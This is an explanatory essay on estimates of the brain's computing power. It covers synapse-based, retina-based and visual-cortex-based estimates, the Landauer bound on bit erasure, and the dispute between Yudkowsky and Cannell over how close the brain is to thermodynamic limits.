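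Parts of some nervous systems seem to have simpler equivalents. A locust neuron that helps the insect avoid collisions appears to use the electrical properties of its dendrites and cell body to multiply and take logarithms, operations a computer could do directly. In crabs, about thirty neurons produce the rhythms that move the stomach. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a small circuit of this kind and found that very different settings could produce similar rhythms, so a useful model doesn't have to get every cell exactly right. But Eve Marder, an expert on the crab circuit, says that its biological details help it switch smoothly between rhythms, and that most models can't do this.

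The brain may also use many neurons to do the work of a few. Neurons are unreliable, so averaging over a group gives a steadier signal, whereas digital components are almost free of noise. Recordings suggest about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. If that redundancy is common, the brain's tasks might need much less than 10^13 FLOP/s. Carlsmith says this question would be his top priority for further research.

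The V100 doesn't justify cutting the brain estimate by a factor of 200,000. That correction is possible for the chip only because people know what it computes. Nobody knows this for most of the brain, and a simplified model could leave out something essential.

### Simulations and the price of detail

Estimates of the compute needed to simulate a whole brain vary far more than estimates of the compute needed to match its abilities. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that a model of groups of neurons would need 10^15 FLOP/s, a network of spiking neurons 10^18, and a model that follows the random behaviour of single molecules 10^43. Most participants at a workshop on brain emulation thought the necessary level of detail would require between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s, but they were not a representative sample of neuroscientists. Henry Markram, who has led attempts to simulate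 the brain in detail, has estimated 10^18 FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation and 4 × 10^29 for one that includes molecules.

Many of these numbers are high because they estimate what it takes to emulate a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues define an emulation as a model that produces the same outputs as a brain through the same internal processes, at some chosen level of detail. Carlsmith requires only that a machine match the brain's performance on tasks, by any method. An AI developer may not need all the detail that preserving the workings of a particular brain could require.

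A single graphics processor (GPU) can simulate an entire nervous system the size of an insect's, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and studies on large clusters of GPUs have approached the scale of the human brain with simplified neurons. A biophysically detailed model of all 86 billion human neurons, with realistic connections, would need an exascale computer, which performs about 10^18 operations per second, to run in real time. That is ten times the figure for the Hodgkin-Huxley model in the table but a millionth of the 10^24 for the Hay model. Either this "detailed" model is much simpler than the Hay model, or 10^24 is far too high.

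The main hardware limits on simulations at the scale of a mammal's brain are now memory and the connections between processors, rather than arithmetic. Researchers also lack the data to make such models behave like real brains. They have had some success with small animals. Models built from wiring maps can now reproduce particular behaviours of the worm *C. elegans*, and whole-brain models of the fruit fly reproduce some known activity in its circuits. But Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. They expect that recording individual cells across the human brain will probably never be possible, so a human model would be very hard to check.

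### How confident to be

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gives a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. These odds are personal judgements, informed partly by estimates from visual function and an energy-based ceiling as well as by counts of synapses and neurons. They allow a substantial chance that the answer lies between 10^15 and 10^21. He thinks the reasons to expect a number below his range are stronger than the reasons to expect one above it.

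Tim Dettmers, an AI researcher, disagreed with estimates this low. In 2015 he estimated that the brain does about 10^21 FLOP/s, after allowing for possible computations in dendrites and other parts of the neuron. That is nearly two million times the practical speed he gave for the fastest computer of 2013. The Beniaguev network, which came five years later, gives his concern about dendrites some support and happens to lead to almost the same number. The match shouldn't count for much, because others have also reached 10^21 by estimating different things. Paul Thagard counted proteins, and Jack Tuszynski counted the states of microtubules, the tiny tubes that help cells keep their shape.

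Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, rejects the assumption that a computer would need a virtual neuron for each real one. A minicolumn in the cortex contains about 100 neurons. Byrnes guesses that a programmer could write one routine to do whatever a minicolumn does, without simulating each neuron. If he is right, the program could omit much of the complexity that Dettmers counted. But nobody knows what a minicolumn does, so how much it could omit is also a guess.

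Byrnes also thinks Carlsmith's estimate of synaptic events is too high, and puts them at 10^13 to 10^14 per second. He considers 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper limit on what general intelligence requires. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card sold for gaming, can do about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

The card reaches this speed only when it multiplies large, dense grids of numbers. Each neuron in the cortex connects to only a small fraction of its neighbours, so a dense grid would have to include perhaps 10^15 possible connections, most of them zero. Updating these 100 times a second would take 10^17 FLOP/s, which is a fair objection to running a copy of the brain's network on a gaming card. However, most of those operations would be multiplications by zero, which better hardware or a different design could avoid.

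## Scaling up from the retina

Counting synapses requires a guess about how much biological detail matters. The alternative, which Carlsmith calls the functional method, is to take a piece of nervous tissue whose job a computer can already do, count the operations the computer needs, and scale that number up to the whole brain. The usual starting point is the retina, the thin sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because it is one of the best-understood neural circuits.

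### Moravec's estimate

The human retina has about 100 million neurons, including the cells that detect light. Their signals converge on about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, treats each ganglion cell as responding to one small patch of the image. The cell signals either an edge, where brightness changes from one place to the next, or motion, where brightness changes over time.

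Robot vision programs, Moravec says, need about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement in a similar video image. He assumes ten images a second, roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate frames. The whole retina then needs:

10^6 ganglion cells × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second

He takes the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 calculations per second for the brain. (A computer instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP, but the difference is small next to the other uncertainties here.)

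This is 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons. Moravec says that is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed spikes a second. His estimate instead assumes very efficient programs that do the work of a thousand neurons at a time without modelling any of them individually.

Moravec's estimate leaves out much of what the retina does, such as anticipating an object's movement, signaling that an expected flash hasn't come, and adapting to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day. Sarpeshkar allowed at least one multiplication for each of the retina's roughly one billion synapses, 12 times a second. That comes to at least 10^10 FLOP/s, ten times Moravec's figure.

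### How many retinas make a brain

Carlsmith scaled Moravec's 10^9 up to the whole brain in several ways:

| Basis for scaling | Brain compared with retina | Calculations per second for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 4,000 to 100,000 times | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Volume | 4,000 to 100,000 times | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10^12 to 10^13 |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 10^14 to 10^15 |
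| Energy use | 4,000 times | 4 × 10^12 |

Estimates scaled up from the retina vary by a factor of 1,000, partly because sources disagree about simple measurements. Moravec puts the retina's weight at 0.02 grams and Sarpeshkar at 0.4 grams. With the heavier retina, scaling by mass, volume or energy use gives about 4 × 10^12, which is within the range from scaling by neuron count. Scaling by synapse count gives a much higher estimate because, on these figures, the retina has only about ten synapses per neuron, compared with 1,000 to 10,000 in the brain as a whole.

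In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that in the 1980s he scaled by a different measure, the number of neurons, and got 10^13, a tenth of his later figure.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg objected to scaling by volume because the retina and cortex have different structures and constraints. The retina has to be flat, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may have much more computing power. Sandberg preferred to compare neurons, and concluded that Moravec's 10^14 might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But his own ratio of 1,000 to 10,000 gives 10^12 to 10^13, which would make Moravec's figure too large.

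Sandberg also made a separate estimate that does support a higher number. He divided the cortex into about 10^8 columns of roughly 100 neurons, each column representing a single state. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10^14 links. At 100 spikes per second and one instruction per spike, that gives 10^16 instructions per second. This is a version of the synapse count with columns in place of neurons, and it depends just as heavily on the assumed firing rate.

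Moravec replied that volume or mass is a far better guide than the number of neurons. He expected evolution to maximise useful computation per unit of volume, because it can produce two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, with the same materials and energy. He had little interest in counting spikes, since "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it".

Moravec's argument about the resources neural tissue requires is reasonable, but it supports scaling by energy use at least as well as scaling by volume, and scaling by energy use gives an estimate 25 times lower than his. He also conceded that the retina is not typical of brain tissue and that his estimate could be too high or too low. Because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin, evolution may have packed more computation into it than into average brain tissue. But the rest of the brain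 doesn't have to be transparent, which may have allowed better designs.

### How the cortex differs

The retina does one specialised set of tasks and probably changes less with experience than the cortex does. E.J. Chichilnisky, a retina researcher whom Carlsmith interviewed, thought this was likely a difference of degree rather than of kind. The difference still matters for the estimate, because a program that detects edges with fixed settings does no computation for learning.

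Retinal signals also flow mostly in one direction, from the light-sensitive cells to the optic nerve. The cortex is recurrent, which means that signals loop back to neurons that have already contributed to them. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) call the evidence for this in the primate visual system unequivocal. Neurons there connect in cycles, most long-range connections run both ways, and researchers can disturb perception by interfering with a visual area just as the returning signals arrive.

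None of this shows that a gram of cortex needs more operations than a gram of retina. Recurrence, for instance, changes where signals go without necessarily changing how much arithmetic each one takes. Several of the retina experts Carlsmith spoke to were fairly sympathetic to scaling up, and Markus Meister told him that the retina is not particularly simplistic compared with other circuits.

### Starting from the visual cortex

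Another way to deal with these differences is to start with the cortex. In artificial neural networks that classify photographs, units in the early layers respond to edges at particular angles, as do neurons in V1, the first cortical area for vision. In 2019, Cadena and colleagues used such a network to predict about half of the explainable variation in the firing of monkey V1 neurons.

Carlsmith uses the EfficientNet-B2 network, which is about as accurate as a person at sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. It takes about 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at the ten images per second that people can recognise. He then has to guess what share of the visual cortex's capacity does this kind of work, and how much extra compute the network would need to be as good as a person in unfamiliar conditions.

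His middle guesses are 1% of the visual cortex and 100 times the compute. The visual cortex has perhaps 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so 1% of it is 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain:

10^10 FLOP/s × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s

Other guesses give answers as low as 10^13 or as high as 3 × 10^17. This range is close to the estimate of 10^13 to 10^17 from counting synapses, and Carlsmith treats it as weak evidence that the synapse-based range isn't far too low.

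The agreement is weak evidence, because he says the guesses are largely made up. Nobody knows what share of the visual cortex classifies objects, or whether the question has an answer. In mice, the V1 neurons that respond to what the animal sees also reflect how it is moving. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The estimate also depends on the choice of task, since a network that locates several objects in a picture can need 300 times as much compute as one that labels the whole picture.

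### Networks that predict spikes

Neuroscientists have also built networks to predict exactly when ganglion cells will fire. These networks need far more compute than Moravec's edge and motion detectors.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer network on the responses of salamander ganglion cells to natural scenes. Its predictions correlated at more than 0.7 with the real responses, close to the 0.8 that measures the consistency of the retina's own responses. The network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP to predict one second of one cell's output, but predicting more cells adds little computation because only the last layer grows. Predicting 2,500 cells therefore takes about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. At that rate, predicting the million ganglion cells of a human retina would take about 10^13 FLOP/s.

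Carlsmith chose the figure of 2,500 cells, and he isn't confident in it. A typical experiment records only 5 to 15 cells. Dividing the network's compute among so few would raise the estimate to about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell, and the total for the retina to 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

Batty and colleagues (2017), in *Multilayer Recurrent Network Models of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses*, modeled primate cells, which are a better guide to human ones. Their network captured about 80% of the variation that a model could explain. It takes about 10^5 FLOP per 0.83-millisecond time step, or 10^8 FLOP/s. If each cell needs its own copy of the network, simulating the whole retina would take about 10^14 FLOP/s.

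Scaling these figures to the brain in the same ways as Moravec's estimate gives 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP/s for the salamander network and 10^17 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the primate network.

### Doing the job or copying the cells

Moravec allows 1,000 calculations per second for each ganglion cell, and the two networks use 10,000 to 100,000 times as many. Part of the gap is because the networks run more often. Moravec's program checks each patch of the image ten times a second, while the salamander network makes about 100 predictions a second and the primate network about 1,200. The rest is because the networks do about 10^5 calculations per cell at each step, compared with Moravec's 100. In the primate network, nearly all of these calculations feed a patch of 31 by 31 pixels into 50 units.

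The two methods also involve different tasks. The networks are trained to predict how many spikes a particular ganglion cell would have produced in the last millisecond. A robot doesn't need that information to detect an edge in front of it.

Moravec's omissions probably also explain some of the gap, though Carlsmith would be surprised if they accounted for four or five orders of magnitude. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts he consulted, expected Moravec's figures for robot vision to be accurate. EfficientNet-B2 is further evidence that the spike-predicting networks use more compute than seeing requires. At ten images a second, it needs about half as much compute as the salamander network, yet it identifies the contents of colour images with 60 times as many input values. The salamander network predicts the output of 2,500 cells from a black-and-white image 50 pixels wide.

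The networks could also be too small, because researchers trained them on a narrow range of scenes and they don't adapt to changes in lighting. Carlsmith counts the networks' high compute figures as weak evidence that the brain needs more than 10^17 FLOP/s, partly because nobody had yet shown that the predictions require networks of this size.

Later work has made the retina look more complicated. Virgili and Marre (2025), in *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, report that simple models, which apply one filter to the image and then a threshold, fail on natural scenes. A two-layer model can often predict responses to still photographs, but moving scenes seem to need at least three. This is true of primates as well as simpler animals. Even the best networks can do poorly on kinds of images they weren't trained on.

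A network that predicts a cell's output well may also compute it differently from the retina. Some ganglion cells respond when a regular series of flashes stops. One group found that a deep network reproduced this response, and inferred from how the network worked that the retina produces it by combining signals from cells with different timing. Later research found that the response instead depends on an inhibitory cell whose synapses weaken with use. Virgili and Marre cite this case to warn against explaining the retina from a network's parts. It is also a reason not to treat the network's operation count as a measurement of the retina's.

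Virgili and Marre propose studying ganglion cells by the tasks they support, such as catching prey or escaping a predator. Any feature of the scene that doesn't help with the task then counts as noise. This is close to Moravec's approach, and it suggests that a machine built for one task could ignore much of what the cells signal. However, one type of cell often serves several tasks, and people use vision for a great many. Programs that perform a few of those tasks with little compute therefore don't show that human vision as a whole needs little compute.

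Estimates of the retina's efficiency depend heavily on whether they count the computation needed to do its job or to copy its cells. If the brain uses 4,000 times as much energy as the retina, the retina runs on about 5 milliwatts. Moravec's count then implies 2 × 10^11 operations per joule, and the primate network's implies 2 × 10^16. The higher figure might matter to someone designing a retinal implant, which has to send the brain signals it can use. But a robot only has to see, and the amount of computation needed to copy a retina is weak evidence of how much seeing requires.

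## The Landauer bound applied to the brain

Estimates based on synapses or the retina start from assumptions about what the brain computes, while a third kind starts from its power consumption. Erasing a bit releases a minimum amount of heat, so a 20-watt brain can erase only a limited number of bits each second, whatever it is computing. That limit is fairly solid, but turning it into a limit on FLOP/s or a measure of the brain's efficiency takes further assumptions. Those assumptions are why one published estimate puts the brain within a factor of two of the Landauer bound and another puts it about a million times away.

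### Why erasing a bit releases heat

Imagine a one-bit memory made of a particle that can rest in either of two wells. The left well means 0 and the right well means 1. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, derive the bound from a memory of this kind:

1. At first, the particle is equally likely to be in either well. Entropy depends on the logarithm of the number of states a system could be in, so the memory's entropy is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin).
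2. A reset pushes the particle into the left well, wherever it started. Only one state remains, and the entropy falls to k ln 1, which is zero.
3. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
4. Adding that much entropy to surroundings at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of heat.

At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this comes to:

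1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 = 3.0 × 10^-21 joules

The heat comes from losing the record of where the particle started. Many computing steps lose information in the same way. An AND gate, a basic circuit that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, outputs 0 for the other three pairs of inputs, so nobody can work out which pair produced a 0.

The full kT ln 2 applies only when 0 and 1 are equally likely beforehand. *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* (Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues, 2017) uses a more general version, in which the minimum is kT times the drop in entropy. Resetting a bit that is already 0 nine times out of ten removes less entropy, so the minimum is 0.33 kT, a little under half of kT ln 2 (0.69 kT).

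### Testing the bound with a bead

Bérut and colleagues reported the first experimental test of the bound in 2012, and the 2015 paper gives more detail. They trapped a glass bead, two thousandths of a millimetre across, in water with a laser that jumped between two spots 10,000 times a second. This created two wells with a barrier between them, and the bead's position in one well or the other represented a bit. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser to lower the barrier, moved the container so that the water dragged the bead towards one well, and then raised the barrier. They repeated this a few hundred times at each setting.

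Slower erasures released less heat. On the fitted curve, pushing the bead for five seconds released about 2.3 kT, more than three times the theoretical minimum of 0.69 kT. Extrapolating to an infinitely slow erasure gave 0.72 kT. In some runs, random jolts from water molecules did part of the work and the heat fell below the minimum, which limits only the average.

The bead ended up in the chosen well at most about 95% of the time, so the erasure was never complete. Bérut and colleagues dealt with this by averaging the heat over only the successful runs, which is an approximation. A review, *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), attributes the incomplete erasure to limited control over the shape of the wells. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) describes a later experiment that replaced the laser's wells with virtual ones, created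 by a trap that responds to the particle's movements. The review also describes an experiment with two unequal wells, where erasing a bit could take less than kT ln 2, as the general version of the bound allows.

### Computing without erasing

Because the bound applies to erasure, a computer could in principle avoid most of the energy loss by erasing very little. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment in which electric charge moved across a resistor. The transfer could lose much less energy than kT ln 2 when it erased no known information.

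A computer can make ordinary arithmetic reversible by keeping some of the inputs. A machine that adds 58 and 23 and stores only 81 has lost information, but if it also keeps the 23, it can recover the 58. Over a long calculation, these saved numbers take up a lot of memory. A reversible computer can clear them by copying out the answer and then running the calculation backwards, which returns its memory to the starting state without erasing the intermediate results.

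David Wolpert, who studies the thermodynamics of computation at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that this avoids the bound. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), he argues that anyone who wants to reuse the machine must eventually erase everything it stored, including the old input, and that this cancels the energy savings.

Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, disagrees in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020). He accepts that new inputs and outputs require some erasure, but says that most interesting computations use far more memory for intermediate results than for inputs or outputs. He also thinks the slowdown is modest, since a method published by Charles Bennett in 1989 makes large computations at worst two or three times slower. Riedel seems to be right about long calculations,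 because running them backwards clears the intermediate results, which make up most of the stored information. Wolpert's objection is stronger for a machine that does little work on each input.

Reversible logic would save today's chips almost no energy. It would avoid the Landauer minimum of 0.69 kT per bit erased, but the chips lose thousands of kT or more per operation for other reasons.

### What 20 watts can pay for

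Dividing the brain's power by the minimum energy per erasure gives:

20 joules per second ÷ 3.0 × 10^-21 joules per erasure = about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second

The relevant temperature is that of the blood and skull, because the brain releases its heat through them. Cold air outside the head doesn't raise the limit on bit erasures per second. Assuming that all 20 watts go to erasing bits is generous, since much of that energy keeps cells alive or carries signals.

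According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Wolpert considers this calculation a legitimate first estimate of the most bits the brain could be erasing, though not one a physics journal would publish. It treats the brain as doing one computation after another, with fresh information each time, whereas a real brain takes in information continuously and does many computations at once. It also ignores correlations between bits in different places and the brain's exchange of heat with more than one reservoir. Wolpert thinks a rigorous version would take a large research project, but he expects the simple one to overestimate the brain's computation substantially, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon.

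### From erasures to FLOP/s

With the "limit method", Carlsmith tries to turn the cap on erasures into a cap on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain. This would be easy if the brain did ordinary digital arithmetic. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers to get one 8-bit result loses at least 8 bits, so 7 × 10^21 erasures would allow about 10^21 multiplications per second.

Real digital circuits also erase intermediate results. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the most efficient existing design for 8-bit multiplication erases 512 bits, which would lower the ceiling to about 10^19. In practice, a chip erases roughly one bit each time a transistor switches, and an 8-bit multiplier has about 3,000 transistors. If each switched once, the ceiling would be about 2 × 10^18.

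But the brain is not made of digital multipliers. An analogue circuit, which represents numbers by the size of a current, can do an 8-bit multiplication with four to eight transistors. Carlsmith therefore gives little weight to the ceilings based on digital circuits.

The deeper problem, he explains, is that a limit on the brain's bit erasures caps the FLOP/s needed to replace it only if each of the brain's operations erases about as many bits as a FLOP does. He illustrates this with his bridge comparison. Suppose each brick needs a pound of mortar, and the builders of a bridge used at most 100,000 pounds. If the bridge is made of bricks, 100,000 bricks must be enough to build another. If it is made of steel, the builders may have used very little mortar for each piece, so the amount of mortar doesn't show how many bricks would do the same job.

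Some computations require many operations but, in principle, no erasures. The product of two primes has only one pair of prime factors, so the factors contain all the information in the original number. A reversible machine could find them without erasing anything, but for a large number it would still need enormously many operations.

Wolpert notes that the brain can carry out some operations directly through its biochemistry, and that these could be hard to simulate in silicon. A chemical reaction that erases only a few bits might take thousands of FLOP to simulate.

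The limit method therefore also relies on the assumptions that each useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average and that one FLOP is enough to do the work of that operation.

### Arguments for the extra assumptions

Riedel thinks it very unlikely that replacing the brain would take more than one FLOP per erasure. He points out that the brain has to discard huge amounts of information to do its job. If a rock is flying at someone's head, for example, the brain has to reduce the information carried by trillions of photons to a decision to dodge left or right. Software that people write for their own purposes also erases many bits. Riedel's confidence depends on a digital computer being able to simulate whatever the brain does without much extra work, and he would be fairly shocked if it couldn't.

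Jared Kaplan, then a physics professor at Johns Hopkins University, likewise expects computing systems to erase roughly one bit per operation, because they don't usually do many complicated things with a bit before discarding it (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020*, 2020). Paul Christiano was less sure that erasure is the default. He told Carlsmith that if evolution had access to useful reversible operations, brains might have relied on them from the start.

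Carlsmith finds arguments about the brain's hardware more convincing. A brain that did many operations per erasure would need components that lose almost no energy, but its known components lose a great deal. A typical cortical spike releases 10^10 to 10^11 kT. Kaplan adds that the brain wastes energy by making its signals large enough to overcome noise, and that it relies on diffusion, which increases entropy. He doubts that anything so big and warm computes reversibly.

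Christiano was also very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computing as one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second, so this would put the ceiling below 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

As Carlsmith recognises, these hardware arguments hardly depend on the Landauer bound. They compare the energy the brain uses with the energy a useful operation seems to require, and without the step about erasure there is no special reason to set that requirement at 0.69 kT. They also concern the parts of the brain that researchers understand. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, thought some of the brain's computation might involve processes that lose very little energy, although he saw no evidence of anything in biology like what reversible-computing engineers do.

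Carlsmith concludes that matching the brain is very unlikely to require more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. This limit is too high to settle most of the disagreements about synapses and dendrites, because even running a Beniaguev network for every neuron would take only 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The 10^24 FLOP/s needed for the detailed Hay model exceeds the limit, so that figure is hard to defend as the amount of computing that human abilities require.

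Kaplan thinks the bound is mainly useful for answering people who say that nobody has any idea how much the brain computes, or that matching it requires a very detailed simulation. He thinks the amount the brain actually computes is many orders of magnitude below the bound. He compares bounding the brain's computation this way to bounding the number of fraudulent votes in an American presidential election by the population of the world.

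### How far the brain is from the bound

The same arithmetic can run in the other direction. If the brain performs a certain number of operations per second, and each erases a certain number of bits, the bound gives the least power that a conventional computer would need to do the same thing:

| Operations per second | Erasures per operation | Minimum power at 310 K | 20 watts compared with the minimum |
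|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1 | 30 nanowatts | 670 million times |
| 10^13 | 1,000 | 30 microwatts | 670,000 times |
| 10^15 | 1 | 3 microwatts | 6.7 million times |
| 10^15 | 1,000 | 3 milliwatts | 6,700 times |
| 10^17 | 1 | 0.3 milliwatts | 67,000 times |
| 10^17 | 1,000 | 0.3 watts | 67 times |

A thousand bit erasures is a reasonable round estimate for an 8-bit multiplication on a digital chip, and one is reasonable for an extremely efficient device. At 10^15 operations per second and 1,000 erasures per operation, the Landauer minimum is 3 milliwatts, about 1/6,700 of the brain's power.

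The gap in the table varies by a factor of ten million even with the brain's power held fixed. Counting only the power used for computation would shrink the gap further. Levy and Calvert attribute only 0.1 to 0.2 watts to computation in the cortex, which is less than the 0.3 watts in the last row. If their figure is close to what the whole brain uses for computation, the brain can't be doing 10^17 operations per second that each erase 1,000 bits.

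The mathematician John von Neumann made an early comparison in lectures in 1949, later published as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. He assumed that the brain has 10^10 neurons, each firing about ten times a second, and that it uses 25 watts. Treating each spike as one binary step gives 2.5 × 10^-10 joules per step, or about 10^11 times the Landauer bound. Each spike reaches thousands of synapses, so counting synaptic events instead of spikes would make the gap thousands of times smaller.

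Sharma estimates that the brain's energy efficiency is about six orders of magnitude below the Landauer bound. His central estimate of 10^16 FLOP/s gives the brain 5 × 10^14 operations per joule, while the bound allows 3.5 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule at 300 kelvin, about 700,000 times as many. That ratio is the brain's distance from the bound only if each operation erases one bit. If each operation erased 1,000 bits, the gap would be a factor of about 700.

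Ma and Guo's *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* gets its figure of 1.26 by starting from far more operations, 6.24 × 10^18 per second. They calculate that these require at least 2.37 watts. That is equivalent to 128 erasures per operation, the number of bits in two double-precision inputs. They compare this minimum with the 3 watts they attribute to the brain's computing and communication, so their result excludes most of the brain's 20 watts.

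Ma and Guo take the number of operations from their own theory, in which groups of neurons store and process information in long patterns of electrical activity. If the brain instead does 10^15 operations per second, the same method puts its energy use nearly 8,000 times above the minimum. The result shows only that their number is not physically impossible, because any estimate below the bound, even one a thousand times lower, would pass the same test. Ma and Guo nonetheless treat the result's closeness to the bound as support for the theory.

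The gap between the brain's energy use and the Landauer bound is largest when only behaviour counts as output. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits of information per second. At 20 watts, that is 2 joules per bit, or about 7 × 10^20 times the Landauer bound. This is a poor measure of how efficiently neurons compute, because it counts only the final choice of action and leaves out the information the brain processes and discards in making it. For example, choosing whether to dodge a rock to the left or right counts as one bit, regardless of how much visual processing the choice required.

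### Where biology comes closer

Living cells can do some kinds of information processing much closer to the bound. Kempes and colleagues studied ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins by joining amino acids in the order a genetic message specifies. The team treats this as a computation because it reliably turns a given input into a particular string in an alphabet of 20 amino acids.

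If all 20 are equally available, selecting the right one reduces entropy by k ln 20, so the minimum energy is about 3 kT. Cells use four ATP molecules to add each amino acid, two to prepare it and two to attach it. Estimates of the usable energy in one ATP molecule run from about 15 to 25 kT, so four provide 60 to 100 kT. The ribosome therefore uses roughly 20 to 30 times the minimum. (Wolpert, one of the paper's authors, gave a less flattering figure of about two orders of magnitude in his interview.)

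A cell also has to replace proteins that break down. When Kempes and colleagues included this replacement, the energy per useful amino acid was higher in small bacteria but approached the figure for the ribosome alone in the largest ones.

The ribosome shows that evolution can produce machinery within a factor of 100 of the bound. This makes it harder to assume that the brain must be wasteful just because it is biological. But it is weak evidence about neurons, which use more than 100,000 times the bound to send a bit even at a synapse. Wolpert expects neurons to be much less efficient than ribosomes, though he says he doesn't know. A ribosome also works on molecules right next to it, while neurons have to send reliable signals over long distances, which may raise their minimum energy far above kT ln 2.

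## The dispute over whether the brain is close to practical limits

In late 2021, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a machine could in principle be far more computationally efficient than a person. He wrote that the brain computes roughly half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature. He noted that a neuron has to pump thousands of ions in and out of every stretch of axon and dendrite to be ready for its next spike. He contrasted this with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes ATP, which may be close to 100% efficient. That enzyme is over 1.5 billion years old, while general intelligence is very recent.

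The passage, which Jacob Cannell quotes in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, includes no calculation. At the Landauer bound, 20 watts is enough for about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second, and dividing that by 500,000 gives 1.4 × 10^16. Yudkowsky's figure is therefore consistent with a brain that does roughly 10^16 operations per second, if each operation counts as one bit erasure.

Cannell, who has a background in deep learning and graphics programming, thinks an operation in the brain is worth much more than that and that most of the apparent waste is unavoidable.

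### Cannell's minimum budget

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimates the minimum power a brain-sized device would need to do the brain's work without reversible computing. He gives small energies in electronvolts (eV), where 1 eV is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules. The Landauer bound at room temperature is about 0.02 eV.

He starts with reliability. A device stores a bit behind an energy barrier, and random heat sometimes knocks the bit over it. The chance of an error is roughly:

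error probability ≈ e^(−E/kT)

Here E is the energy of the bit. At 0.02 eV the chance of error is close to one half, which makes the bit useless. At 0.1 eV it is 1 or 2%, and at 1 eV it is around 10^-17. Cannell therefore uses 0.1 eV for a noisy step and 1 eV, about 50 times the Landauer bound, for a fast and reliable one.

Next come the wires. Cannell treats a wire as a chain of tiny elements, each of which has to receive the bit and pass it on, losing the bit's energy every time. He makes each element about a nanometre long, roughly the quantum wavelength of an electron with 1 eV of energy. Sending one bit along one nanometre then takes about 10^-19 joules. With about 10^18 nanometres of axon and dendrite (a million kilometres) carrying 10 bits per second, the brain's wiring needs:

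10^18 nanometres × 10 bits per second × 10^-19 joules = 1 watt

Using less reliable signals or lower bit rates would bring this down to about 0.1 watts.

The last part of the budget is for synapses, where Cannell counts each synaptic event as roughly one analogue multiplication. An analogue current made of N charged particles fluctuates randomly by about the square root of N, so distinguishing the 256 levels of an 8-bit number takes about 256², or 65,536, particles, which Cannell rounds to 100,000. At 0.1 eV per particle, one multiplication takes about 10^-15 joules, and 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications per second take 0.1 to 1 watt. According to Cannell, a typical synaptic transmission also moves about 100,000 ions across the receiving neuron's membrane.

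Cannell estimates that wiring and synapses together need at least 0.2 to 2 watts. He concludes that the brain is probably within an order of magnitude or so of the limit for a device its size, though a smaller device could do better because its wires would be shorter. But the brain's full 20 watts is 10 to 100 times his estimated minimum.

### Whether a reliable bit has to waste its energy

The most direct reply was *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, published in April 2023 by a writer using the name DaemonicSigil. DaemonicSigil accepts that a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but points out that a computer erasing the bit can recover most of that energy and has to lose only kT ln 2 as heat. Cannell had cited a paper by the reversible-computing researcher Michael Frank for the higher figure. DaemonicSigil found that Frank assumes complete loss only temporarily,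 and explains in the paper's next section that some of the energy is recoverable.

Cannell answered that he was writing about conventional computers, which do lose all of that energy. He also argued that kT ln 2 is enough energy to erase a bit only if the erasure is infinitely slow or fails half the time.

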